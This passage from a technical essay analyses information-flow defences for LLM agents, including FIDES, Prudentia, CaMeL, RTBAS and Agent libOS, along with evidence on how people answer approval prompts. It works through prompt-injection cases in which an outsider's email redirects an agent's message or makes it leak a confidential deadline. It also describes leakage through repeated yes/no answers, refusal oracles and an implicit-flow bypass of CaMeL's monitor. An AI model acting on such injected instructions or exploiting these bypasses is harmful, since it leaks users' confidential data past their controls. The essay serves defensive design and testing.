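On AgentDojo, this strictness cut task completion from 53.0% with the flow checks off to 29.0% with them on. On a version that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans that passed untrusted tool results to tools requiring trusted input, as happens when an agent summarizes outside email. Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of these tasks with finer labels, separate requirements for each argument, and narrow endorsements.

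The tests provide only weak evidence about security. No attack succeeded on the standard benchmark with the flow checks on, but only 0.4% succeeded with them off, so fixing the plan in advance stopped nearly all of these attacks. Girrens and Wang say that the attacks barely test the danger specific to persistent agents, in which harmful data stays in storage until a later request uses it.

SPA also has difficulty with mailboxes that mix trusted and untrusted email. It checks a plan before the emails arrive, so it has to label the results of a mail search in advance, based on the tool and its inputs. Ben's email and the stranger's would get the same label if the same search returned both. To select trusted sources, the company would need a separate tool that returns only authenticated internal email.

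### A product version and an adaptive test

In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental implementation of FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers label their data sources and state which labels each tool accepts. The framework hides untrusted results from the main model by default, and it treats anything a quarantined model writes as untrusted too.

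The product uses three confidentiality levels ("public", "private" and "user identity") instead of lists of readers. A company could limit its email tool to public data, which would block the summary for Lee. But a developer can't use the levels to specify that Ben may read the dates and Lee may not. If the developer has enabled approvals, a blocked call becomes a request to the user. The exception for Lee would then come from Ana's approval of that call, not automatically from the trusted context of her original request.

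The framework's main weakness is that it treats a tool's results as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label the tool. If the mail search were unlabelled, E3 would count as trusted and E2 as public, so the agent could send Lee the salary without failing either kind of check. Microsoft asks developers whether a stricter default would be better, and it clearly would be for a mailbox that contains both salaries and strangers' emails.

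Labels can also be wrong when the software works as intended. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems generally trust the user's own input, even though someone may trick the user into pasting in outside text. If Ana copied part of E3 into her request, the agent would treat the stranger's words as hers.

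The main criticism of FIDES and similar defences is that researchers have mostly tested them against fixed sets of attacks. Earlier defences, which tried to make the model itself resist injections, also did well in such tests, but many failed once attackers could adapt to them. A defence that runs outside the model and checks its actions should be harder to beat, but success against a fixed benchmark doesn't establish this.

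Narisetty and colleagues tested another such defence, Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls with explicit rules. It held up against a hand-written attack designed with Progent in mind. They consider the result encouraging but far from conclusive, because they used one small model and one attack template and didn't test FIDES. They also say that defences of this kind cover confidentiality and indirect leaks least well. If an injection adds a salary to an email that Ana asked for, the leak falls in this area, because she wanted every tool call in the run.

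## User approval as declassification

An agent can show Ana the finished summary and send it to Lee only after she clicks "Approve". Ana knows what she wants Lee to have and can see whether the salary is in the text, so her approval seems to solve a problem that labels can't. Many agents ask for a person's approval before they do anything consequential. But the click is a deliberate release only under certain conditions, and a system can meet just some of them.

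### Four premises

The argument that Ana's click declassifies the summary runs as follows:

1. Ana has the authority to release this information to Lee.
2. Ana saw what the agent would send.
3. Ana understood what it would tell him.
4. The agent sent what Ana approved.

If all four are true, Lee learns something because a person entitled to tell him decided to. Otherwise, the log contains an approval, but nobody with authority knowingly approved this release.

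Ana has the authority to release the delivery dates if the company lets project members release them, but she has no authority to release the salary, and clicking to approve doesn't give her any. The monitor therefore has to determine, before it shows her a prompt, which data her approval could release.

The second premise is false if the approval prompt shows only "Send email to Lee?", the first lines of a long message, or the name of an attachment.

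The third is harder to secure. Ana would notice "The new hire earns 84,000." She might miss "Delivery by 12 June would still be acceptable," because it looks like one of the dates she asked for, but it reveals to a supplier how late he can deliver. She can't detect some releases however carefully she reads. If a planted instruction has made the choice between "morning" and "afternoon" depend on the salary, Ana sees only the word "morning".

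The fourth premise is false if the model rewrites the summary after the approval, or if the agent looks up Lee's address again and gets a different Lee's address. Software alone can guarantee this premise. It can enforce the first if the company has recorded who may release what, but the second and third also depend on Ana.

### Four kinds of permission

A system can treat several different actions by Ana as permission to send Lee something.

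| Ana's action | What she can inspect at that point | What Lee may then receive |
|---|---|---|
| She types the original request | Nothing, since the summary doesn't exist yet | Whatever summary the agent writes |
| She approves one call | The finished message and the address | That message, once |
| She relabels E1 so that Lee may read it | E1, but no message based on it | Anything the agent writes from E1, any number of times |
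| She sets a standing rule that allows emails to Lee | Nothing | Anything, including text from emails that nobody has written yet |

Approving a single call is the only option that can satisfy all four premises, because only then does Ana have a finished message to read. Relabelling E1 nearly satisfies them if she would be happy to forward the whole email.

In Prudentia, the agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, the original request can be the only permission anyone gives. If a quarantined model writes the Harbour summary, the either-or rule lets the agent send the email without asking Ana for approval. When she decided that Lee should get a summary, no one knew what it would contain.

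*Agent libOS* separates standing permission to use a tool from permission to release data, which can be confused. When its runtime asks a person about an operation, the person can answer "always allow", "always deny" or "ask each time", and a separate kind of permission covers a single use. These answers determine whether the agent may perform the operation. A second check determines whether this data may go to this recipient, and both checks must pass. Ana could therefore answer "always allow" for the email tool without releasing any private email.

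### Endorsing a to-do list and declassifying an email

Prudentia lets the user endorse data but has no equivalent for declassification. In the to-do list example from Kolluri and colleagues, endorsing one email replaces ten approvals. The planning model can also skip both endorsement and approval. In one published run, the user asks for descriptions of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent only has to display these, so it opens the untrusted text without endorsement and finishes without asking the user for approval.

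A matching operation for confidentiality would let Ana declassify E1 to Lee once, after which the agent could send him anything based on it. Kolluri and colleagues leave this operation out because the right decision depends on the situation. That reason applies more strongly to declassifying E1 than to endorsing the to-do list. Ana can see all ten instructions when she endorses the list, and they won't change, but declassifying E1 permits messages that don't exist yet. The first message might give Lee the delivery date, and the second might answer his follow-up question with Ben's remark about the delay.

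An endorsement also depends on the situation, which makes the difference smaller. The stranger's question about the budget is harmless if the agent answers only Ana, but not if the agent is writing to Lee. Under Prudentia's either-or rule, an endorsement can also have the effect of a declassification, because it keeps the conversation trusted. If one of the ten items is "send Lee the project status", Ana's click on the list permits that release before the agent has written the message. The argument against blanket declassification also applies here, and a designer could address it by requiring separate approval for sending anything outside the reader set.

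### Exact release

*Agent libOS* describes a permission that is about as narrow as possible. Each recipient has an entry in a registry, which sets the most sensitive data that the recipient may get. Some data below that limit still requires a person's decision, and in that case the runtime can ask for an exact one-shot release. An approval applies only to a particular combination of:

- the agent process and the operation it requested;
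- the recipient, its level of trust and the current version of the registry;
- a digest of the payload, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes;
- the versions of the source data, and their labels;
- the record of what the current task may do, and any relevant state of the target;
- a deadline.

The agent can use the release only once and can't pass it to another process. If the model changes a word of the summary, the digest no longer matches and Ana has to decide again. She also has to decide again if the dates came from a shared document that Ben has since edited, even if the summary is unchanged, because the delivery date she approved may no longer be correct.

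For the Harbour email, the data-flow check has roughly this form:

(clear(Lee, ℓ) or release(m, Lee, V, ℓ)) and integrity(ℓ) ≥ minimum(email tool)

Here m is the message, V is the set of source versions, and ℓ is their combined label. The first part is true if Lee is allowed to receive such data without a release, or if there is an unused release for this exact message. The second part requires the sources to be trustworthy enough for the email tool.

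A release makes the first part true without changing ℓ, so the next message still has to pass the check by itself. If the runtime instead added Lee to the summary's label, the agent could send him the summary again next month or reuse parts of it in other emails. Lowering the label of stored data requires a separate administrative permission, which the model's memory tools can't request.

Because the release appears only in the first part of the condition, it can't make up for low integrity. Suppose the company requires trusted data for emails to suppliers. A summary of all three emails then fails the second part even if Ana approves it, because E3 was among its sources. Although Ana has read the summary, she can vouch only for what it contains, and the "morning" example shows that an attacker's influence needn't be visible there. The agent therefore has to write a new summary without E3.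 If a company finds this too inconvenient, it can set a lower integrity minimum for the tool, and Ana's approval would then be enough.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies the same idea to the results of an action. Its system, EffectMatch, displays a description of the expected result and includes the same description in a signed, single-use permission. If a customer asks to cancel the unshipped items in an order, business rules first determine which items qualify, the refund amount and the refund method. The person approves this result, and the system then checks the agent's execution against it. For an email, the person would approve the text and the recipients.

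These mechanisms secure the fourth premise, but they don't establish that the person read the message. *Agent libOS* treats the person who grants a release as one of its trusted components.

### Asking less often

If the agent asks Ana about every tool call, she may stop reading the prompts. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI's customisable GPTs for requiring confirmation of every call. Their system asks the user to confirm a call only if the call fails an integrity or confidentiality check.

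Such checks would fail constantly if every email in the conversation counted as a source of every later call. RTBAS therefore uses a screener to select the parts of the conversation that matter for the next step and hides the rest from the model. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each piece of input affects the output. Since the model can't copy hidden text, a screening mistake is more likely to leave out something useful than to leak something private.

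For the Harbour request, the screener might keep E1 and hide E2 and E3. The call would still fail the confidentiality check because Lee may not read E1, so RTBAS would ask Ana to approve the call. She would then have to judge a message based on one email instead of three.

Some tool calls need user approval even if the labels are perfect. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to find a recipe for lamingtons and buy any special ingredients. The recipe comes from an untrusted website, and the user wants it to determine what the agent buys. No integrity check can distinguish this purchase from an attack that adds an item to the shopping list, so RTBAS leaves the decision to the user.

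On AgentDojo, RTBAS prevented all the targeted attacks and reduced task completion under attack by about 2%. In a separate test of accidental leaks, RTBAS and a version with perfect knowledge of the dependencies allowed the same calls without asking the user in all but one task.

#### Counting interventions

Kolluri and colleagues use the number of prompts to compare agents. Their first measure, the intervention load, is the total number of calls that need a person's approval across all the tasks the agent completes. The second, TCR@k, is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k interventions each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without any.

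The table compares Prudentia with FIDES on the AgentDojo tasks, under the same policies.

| Model | Load, FIDES | Load, Prudentia | TCR@0, FIDES | TCR@0, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The paper's headline results are that Prudentia cuts the load by up to 1.9 times (with o4-mini) and completes up to 9 percentage points more tasks without help (with o3-mini). The gains with GPT-5 were much larger, but GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES on both measures. Prudentia requires the model to plan around the policies, and according to the paper, models trained to reason handle this complexity better. The load also has to be read together with the completion rate, because an agent that fails more tasks has fewer interventions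 to count.

No person approved anything in these experiments. The researchers counted the calls that failed a policy check in runs without an attack, and assumed that a person would approve them. They also assumed that a person would stop any harmful call. The results therefore measure how often each agent would interrupt the user, but not how well the user would answer.

### How people answer the prompts

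Evidence from working systems suggests that this assumption is much too optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93%. In its survey, 47.7% of respondents believed that they read permission requests carefully.

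A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless if nearly all the requests are harmless. To find out how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

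These results come from a company explaining why it was replacing manual prompts with that classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ana. But the figures are low enough to matter even if ordinary users do several times better. Asking less often also has limits, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved more than four in five dangerous commands.

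Users may read an email more carefully than a command when asked to approve it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A summary, like a plan, is ordinary prose, and the user has a view about what it should contain. But some of those rejections will have been about preferences rather than danger, so the figure doesn't show that users would notice a confidential detail.

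The classifier's better score also doesn't make it a substitute for Ana. Detecting a destructive command is a different task from deciding whether Lee should know the delivery date, and being good at the first doesn't give the classifier authority over the second. Anthropic's design partly reflects this. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

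#### Habituation

People also become less critical with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents, over 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. The reviewers may have responded reasonably to learning that the agents' work was usually acceptable. Even so, Ana will be least attentive to a rare bad release when it follows a long series of good summaries.

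Some people stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a user who approves a short command that runs a script authorises whatever the script contains.

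Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that if a bank claims people supervise an agent's actions, but the approval logs show that those people accept requests reflexively, the claim should count as false.

#### Better information on the screen

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people decide better when they see more information. In one scenario, very similar to Ana's, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the individual invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are permitted, and nothing in the file's name indicates a problem.

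The researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the approval screen, 20 to each. Every participant judged six legitimate requests and six that broke the user's instructions.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
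| The same, with the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The fourth screen adds a sentence saying, for example, that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The sentence uses only facts already on the third screen and doesn't label the request as a violation. Participants approved fewer unsafe requests and decided faster with the fourth screen than with the third, but the study was too small to settle whether it improves decisions. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

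These participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, even with the plainest prompt. They knew that judging requests was their whole task, and half of the requests were unsafe. Ana would see an unsafe summary far less often and would usually be busy with something else, so she might perform more like the testers. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

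#### Rules that people set in advance

Standing rules could spare Ana most of the prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or publicly announcing the user's trip. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

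Participants who set their own rules gave the least protection. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the seven extra ones, and those with the model's help approved 46.1%. Participants with rules approved 66.8% of the extra actions that reached them as prompts. Their "never" rules had already blocked some actions, so these prompts came disproportionately from more permissive people. But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because 60.4% of this group's extra actions went ahead even after including those that the rules blocked or allowed automatically.

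Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow", so the rules rarely settled anything in advance. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at the time. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since many people may have been glad for the agent to phone the airport. It is harder to explain in this way why 17 of the 23 people whom the agent asked let it read private messages. The simulation involved no real accounts, and Yan added some participants to the third group after the initial random assignment.

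Developers seem far more willing to give standing permission. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The number of prompts may explain the difference. Yan's participants saw at most 18, while a developer can face hundreds in a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how repeatedly clicking through prompts leads people to stop paying close attention.

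Neither pattern is reassuring for the Harbour email. If Ana sets the rule for supplier emails to "ask", she still has to judge each message well, and if she sets it to "allow", the messages are sent without anyone judging them.

### What the screen should show

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. A prompt for releasing private data needs at least the full payload, the recipient, the sources and any untrusted influence. For a bad Harbour summary, it could look like this:

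| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Ana's request | "Summarise the week's emails about the Harbour project and send the summary to Lee" |
| Recipient | Lee's full name, address and employer, marked "outside the company" |
| Full message | "Delivery is due on 12 May. The new hire earns 84,000." |
| Sources | An email from Ben, an email from HR and an email from an outside sender |
| Untrusted influence | The model had the outside sender's email in its input when it wrote this message |
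| Consequence | Lee would receive text based on Ben's and HR's emails, which he may not read |

Most of these parts follow from the design principles that Hossain and colleagues propose. The screen should repeat the user's instructions word for word, show the exact action, state its consequence in one place, and let the user check each claim against the events behind it. The screen should also indicate when the system doesn't know where some of the text came from. Kolluri and colleagues similarly suggest showing the data's labels and origins, since an attacker can't alter the labels.

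An attacker can also manipulate the approval dialog, so trusted code should build it from the monitor's records, not from the agent's description of what it is doing. The records can still contain errors. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test, and a person relying on it would get no warning about the rest.

The list of sources may help Ana more than the text of the summary does. She asked about a delivery and has no reason to expect HR among the sources, so seeing it there could alert her even if the summary mentions the salary only indirectly. Besides letting her approve or refuse, the screen could use the list to offer a new summary written from Ben's email alone, which would exclude both the salary and the stranger's influence.

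Ana could make that choice before the agent writes anything. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 participants that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study was about efficiency, not leaks. For Harbour, the agent could first list the three emails and ask Ana which ones it may use in Lee's summary. Answering that is easier than finding a confidential detail in finished prose, but she would still have to approve the final text, because Ben's email contains the remark about the delay.

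Showing Ana the full payload works for a hundred-word summary, but she will approve a forty-page attachment without reading it. When the payload is that long, the agent should send less or put the information into a fixed form that she can check quickly.

If the summary draws on HR's email, the screen shouldn't show Ana an "Approve" button. She can ask for a version that doesn't draw on the email, or the agent can pass the request to HR.

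## Testing a complete release policy

A system is only as secure as its weakest point, so network defenders have to guard the whole perimeter. Sabelfeld and Sands want to apply the same principle to declassification by combining policies for its separate dimensions into one "policy perimeter". The Harbour request is small enough to write such a policy in full and try to break it.

### One policy for the Harbour email

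Suppose E1 gives 12 May as the date delivery is due and 12 June as the latest date the company could accept. Lee is allowed to learn the first date but not the second. He gets a fixed sentence filled in with a date, a status ("on schedule" or "late"), or both, instead of a free-form summary.

The policy applies when the agent tries to send a message m to a set of recipients R and some of them aren't in m's reader set. Other messages need only the ordinary reader-set check.

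| Clause | In plain words | Condition on send(R, m) |
|---|---|---|
| What | The message is the fixed sentence, any date in it appears in E1, and E1 is its only private source | form(m) ∧ private(m) ⊆ {E1} |
| Who | The person who approved the send belongs to the Harbour group, and the only recipient is Lee, at his address in the company directory | approver ∈ Harbour ∧ R = {address(Lee)} |
| Where | The message goes through the company's mail gateway | route = gateway |
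| When | There is an unused approval for exactly this message and recipient, and Lee has had fewer than three releases | unused(R, m) ∧ sent(Lee) < 3 |
| Robustness | Only trusted data influenced the decision to send and the content | trusted(call) ∧ trusted(m) |

The gateway allows the send only if What ∧ Who ∧ Where ∧ When ∧ Robustness holds.

Here private(m) lists the private emails in the model's input when it wrote m. The "what" clause doesn't apply to E3 because E3 is public, but the robustness clause does because E3 is untrusted.

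R has to include everyone who will receive the message. *Agent libOS* has the same requirement, because clearing the main recipient doesn't clear the people in copy. It also checks again immediately before sending instead of relying on an earlier preview. For Harbour, the second check matters if Lee's directory entry changes after Ana clicks "Approve".

### Five requests

The test assumes that Ana approves every message the agent shows her. This is pessimistic but sensible given the evidence on approval prompts, and it means the other clauses must work even when she isn't paying attention.

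- **As Ana meant it.** A quarantined model reads E1 and fills in "12 May" and "on schedule".
- **Recipient from E3.** The stranger writes that Lee has a new address, and the agent uses it for the same message.
- **Content from E3.** The stranger writes that Lee needs "the final deadline". A model that reads E1 and E3 together fills in 12 June.
- **Twenty small questions.** After the original email, Lee phones Ana and asks about twenty possible delivery dates, one at a time. She types in each question, and the agent emails him "on schedule" or "late".
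- **Edited after approval.** Ana approves the message with 12 May. The mail server is busy, and before the agent tries again, the model rewrites the message from E1 with 12 June.

| Request | Result | Deciding clause | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Ana meant it | Allow | All five hold | The date and status, or 12 June if the model picks the wrong date |
| Recipient from E3 | Block | Who | Nothing |
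| Content from E3 | Block | Robustness | Nothing, but the stranger has delayed Lee's email |
| Twenty small questions | Allow two, block 18 | When (the limit of three) | Two answers about the latest acceptable date |
| Edited after approval | Block | When (the exact approval) | Nothing |

The first row has a weakness, because a wrong date would pass all five clauses. Costa and colleagues point out that models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

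The twenty questions pass the "what" clause because "late" is a permitted status, and code can't check which question the model has answered. Although Lee chose every question, they also pass the robustness clause because Ana typed them. If Lee thinks the limit lies in the 64 days after 12 May, each well-chosen question halves the number of possible dates. Two answers leave him with 16 dates, and six would identify 12 June.

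Lee could also learn from a refusal. Garby and colleagues describe this problem in CaMeL, whose monitor runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop. Whether the monitor blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a program that keeps retrying can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. The Harbour policy has the same problem because the gateway accepts a date only if it appears in E1. Anyone who could make the agent try different dates and see the refusals would find 12 June without receiving an email. The gateway should therefore report refusals only to Ana and limit the number of attempts.

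### Removing one clause at a time

| Clause removed | Request that goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What | As Ana meant it | The model can write from E1 and E2, and Lee may get the salary |
| Who | Recipient from E3 | The stranger gets the date and status |
| Where | All four that the policy blocks | The agent can use a calendar invitation or a script instead |
| When | Twenty small questions; edited after approval | Lee learns the latest acceptable date |
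| Robustness | Content from E3 | Lee gets 12 June |

The other clauses depend on the "where" clause. They check sources, approvals and counts recorded at the gateway, so the monitor has nothing to check when a script makes a web request that bypasses the gateway. *Agent libOS* therefore places its checks at the operation that touches the resource, and warns that wrapping a tool in a confirmation step isn't enough.

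Other clauses also depend on the "what" clause. Three releases are a tight limit only because the "what" clause keeps each message short, and the Harbour group's approval is sufficient only because the clause makes E1 the sole private source. A more general policy would require approval from the owner of every source, which would block release of the salary even without the "what" clause.

A company might want more of this overlap. If the robustness clause also required a trusted address, the stranger's address would fail two checks, and a mistake in one wouldn't expose the dates. For that request, the removal test would then show no harm from dropping the "who" clause, although the policy would still need it when Ana herself picks the wrong Lee.

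### The principles of declassification

Five examples can't show that a policy has no other holes. Sabelfeld and Sands offer a more general check, a set of principles that a sound definition of security should normally satisfy. They don't think every policy must satisfy every principle, but they treat a failure as a sign of a possible vulnerability that the designer has to explain.

The principles apply to a definition of which programs are secure. For Harbour, an agent counts as secure if every message it sends either passes the ordinary reader-set check or satisfies the five clauses.

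#### Semantic consistency

Replacing part of a program with code that behaves identically must not change whether the program satisfies the policy, if neither the old code nor the new code declassifies anything.

The Harbour policy fails this test. Suppose one version of the agent opens only E1, while another opens E1 and E2 but discards E2 unread. Both produce the same message. If the monitor counts every opened email as a source, it allows the first version and blocks the second. Sabelfeld and Sands show that any definition that relies on a type checker or another computable analysis will have some failures of this kind, because no such analysis can recognise every pair of equivalent programs.

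This failure only blocks a harmless message, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can also make the more dangerous error of letting private information out. CaMeL blocks the simple program that emails "rich!" when an account balance is high. An equivalent program sets a variable to "true", changes it to "false" if the balance is low, and sends the email if the variable is still "true". When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable doesn't run, so CaMeL doesn't mark the variable as secret and the email goes out. Testers should therefore test each forbidden flow with several equivalent programs.

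#### Conservativity

A program that declassifies nothing should count as secure exactly if it satisfies noninterference. Lux and Mantel replace this principle with two others, which together imply it:

- Relaxation: every program that satisfies noninterference counts as secure.
- Noninterference up-to: every secure program would satisfy noninterference if a monitor stopped it just before its first declassification.

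The Harbour policy can fail either one. A monitor that keeps a single label for the whole conversation violates relaxation, because it blocks even a harmless greeting to Lee. This makes the agent less useful but reveals no private information.

A violation of noninterference up-to does leak information. Suppose the agent emails Lee "More details soon" while it waits for Ana's approval, but only if E1 says the project is late. The text is public, so it passes a reader-set check on the payload. But Lee can infer the project's status from receiving the email, before anyone has released it. To prevent this, the reader-set check must also cover the label of the decision to send. FIDES restricts only direct flows and omits this check.

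Lux and Mantel's version is stronger than conservativity because it also restricts programs that later declassify something. A practical test based on it is to stop the agent just before it uses Ana's approval and compare everything Lee has received under two versions of E1. The robustness clause doesn't replace this test because, as Lux and Mantel point out, robust declassification fails noninterference up-to, since it accepts any leak that is the same whatever the attacker does.

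#### Monotonicity of release

Marking more operations as declassifications must not turn a secure program into an insecure one. Sabelfeld and Sands illustrate a failure with a policy that lets a program release either an encryption key or the encrypted message, but not both. A program that releases only the key is secure under this policy, but adding a declassification of the message makes it insecure, even if that declassification reveals nothing.

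The limit of three releases can fail in the same way. If a developer marks a public "Thank you" to Lee as a release and the gateway counts it, an agent that later sends three permitted messages goes over the limit. The gateway can avoid this by counting only messages that fail the ordinary reader-set check. Extra approvals from Ana are harmless because each one permits only the message it was given for.

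#### Non-occlusion

A declassification must not hide another leak. An unreachable declassification can do exactly this, as in a program by Sabelfeld and Sands in which h and h′ are secret, and l and l′ are public:

h := 0
l := declassify(h)
if l = 42 then l′ := declassify(h′)
l′ := h′

The value of l is 0, so the declassification in the third line never happens. The last line then copies h′ to a public variable, which is a plain leak.

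Some definitions nevertheless accept the program because they treat a released secret as if it could have had any value. On that assumption, l could be 42, so the third line could run and h′ could also have any value. The last line could then output anything, whatever h′ really was, so the leak does not violate the definition. Delimited release has a related weakness, as in the earlier program that releases h × h.

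An auditor can miss a leak in an agent's log in the same way. Suppose Ana approves sending "Delivery is due on 12 May" to Lee on Monday, but the agent never sends it. On Thursday, the agent emails Lee the salary. If the auditor checks only whether somebody approved an email to Lee before Thursday, they will find Monday's approval and conclude that Thursday's email was permitted.

The "when" clause would block Thursday's email at the gateway because Monday's approval names a different text. *Agent libOS* states a more general rule, that no event, audit record or other evidence counts as permission. A record can show that someone gave permission earlier, but it can't replace missing permission. For audits, the gateway should store each send with the approval it used up. An auditor checking Thursday's email would then find that it used none.

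A definition of security can satisfy the previous three principles (semantic consistency, conservativity and monotonicity) and still let a single declassification excuse every other leak in the run. Sabelfeld and Sands show this with a deliberately bad definition called naive release. It accepts a program if, for any two runs, either the attacker sees the same thing in both or at least one of them executes a declassification. A company follows much the same rule if it accepts any run whose log contains an approval.

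Non-occlusion is also the hardest principle to state formally. Deciding whether a declassification masks a leak requires a definition of a leak, and that definition would itself have to pass the test for non-occlusion. Lux and Mantel therefore add principles they can formalise, such as noninterference up-to, instead of formalising this one.

#### Trailing attacks

If insecure code that uses only new variables is added to the end of a secure program that terminates, the combined program must not count as secure. Sabelfeld and Sands found that one definition of security, which requires noninterference until a condition is met, fails this test because it stops checking after the last expected declassification. Under that definition, a password checker could still count as secure if an attacker added code that leaks a different secret after the checker announces its result.

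For an agent, the added code could be Ana's next task. Suppose the email to Lee has gone out, and Ana then asks for help with a staffing plan that uses E2. A system that clears the conversation's label after an approved send would let the agent email Lee the salary. The Harbour policy passes this test because using an approval leaves the labels unchanged and the gateway checks every send separately.

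Lux and Mantel's principle of persistence makes this easier to test. It requires a secure program to remain secure after every step of its execution. Weak persistence requires this only immediately after a declassification. A tester can send the permitted email, keep the conversation, saved files and release count, and then run the other four requests from that state. Starting each test with a fresh agent would miss a label that disappears after the first release. The same check should cover handoffs to other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes SafeFlow, which tracks risk labels through a graph of tasks, messages, tool events and agent states.

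#### Protection from an attacker's input

Under Lux and Mantel's principle of protection, an excluded attacker can't cause or prevent a release.

The policy alone can't guarantee this, as the request with content from E3 shows. If the stranger's text gets into the draft, the gateway blocks the message, so the stranger has decided that Lee gets nothing. The agent satisfies the principle only if it keeps E3 out of the first draft or reliably writes a new one from E1 after the refusal.

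The principle is also weaker than robust declassification in one respect, because it covers only whether a release happens, not what it contains. Without the robustness clause, the stranger could change the date from 12 May to 12 June, and a test for protection would find no problem because the email still went out as planned.

### When one step is a language model

The principles come from research on programs in which every step has a defined meaning. Nobody can specify exactly what a language model will do with E1, but some guarantees don't require such a specification.

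Garby and colleagues represent a language model as a probability distribution over responses, given the conversation so far. Their proof of noninterference holds for any such distribution. It also makes no assumption about how the program interprets the response, so it covers code that the model writes. That code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, and its results keep that label. However, the proof requires that the response depend only on the conversation. If a provider's memory feature carried text from E2 into a call meant to see only E1, the guarantee would no longer apply.

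Principles about labels, routes and approvals therefore carry over, while those about meaning don't.

| Principle | Provable for any model | Needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | For ordinary code, if the analysis is precise enough | Every new model version or reworded prompt |
| Noninterference up-to | Yes, if labels cover decisions as well as text | Whether the labels on real data are correct |
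| Monotonicity of release | Yes, because it concerns the gateway's rule | Nothing about the model |
| Non-occlusion | Only for leaks outside the permitted message | What the permitted message reveals |
| Trailing attacks and persistence | Yes, if labels and counts survive each task | Whether saved files and memories keep them |
| Protection | Yes, if the attacker's text never reaches the draft or the decision to send | How often attacks stop or trigger a release, if it does |

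Semantic consistency is weakened most, because two prompts that mean the same thing to Ana can lead the model to choose different dates. The company therefore can't treat them as interchangeable, and it has to repeat its tests whenever the provider updates the model.

Non-occlusion fails inside the permitted message because a real leak can look the same as the intended release. Garby and colleagues make this criticism of FIDES's option to let Booleans and other small values pass a policy. In a given run, nobody can tell which of the two such a value is. For example, "Late" could be the project's status or an answer to Lee's question about 1 June.

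For Harbour, a tester could prepare two versions of E1 with the same delivery date but different latest acceptable dates, 12 June and 26 June. If the agent works as intended, any given message is equally likely to reach Lee with either version. The tester can only estimate these probabilities from repeated runs, and rare leaks are easy to miss. If the latest acceptable date leaks in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent runs will show no leak. With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%.

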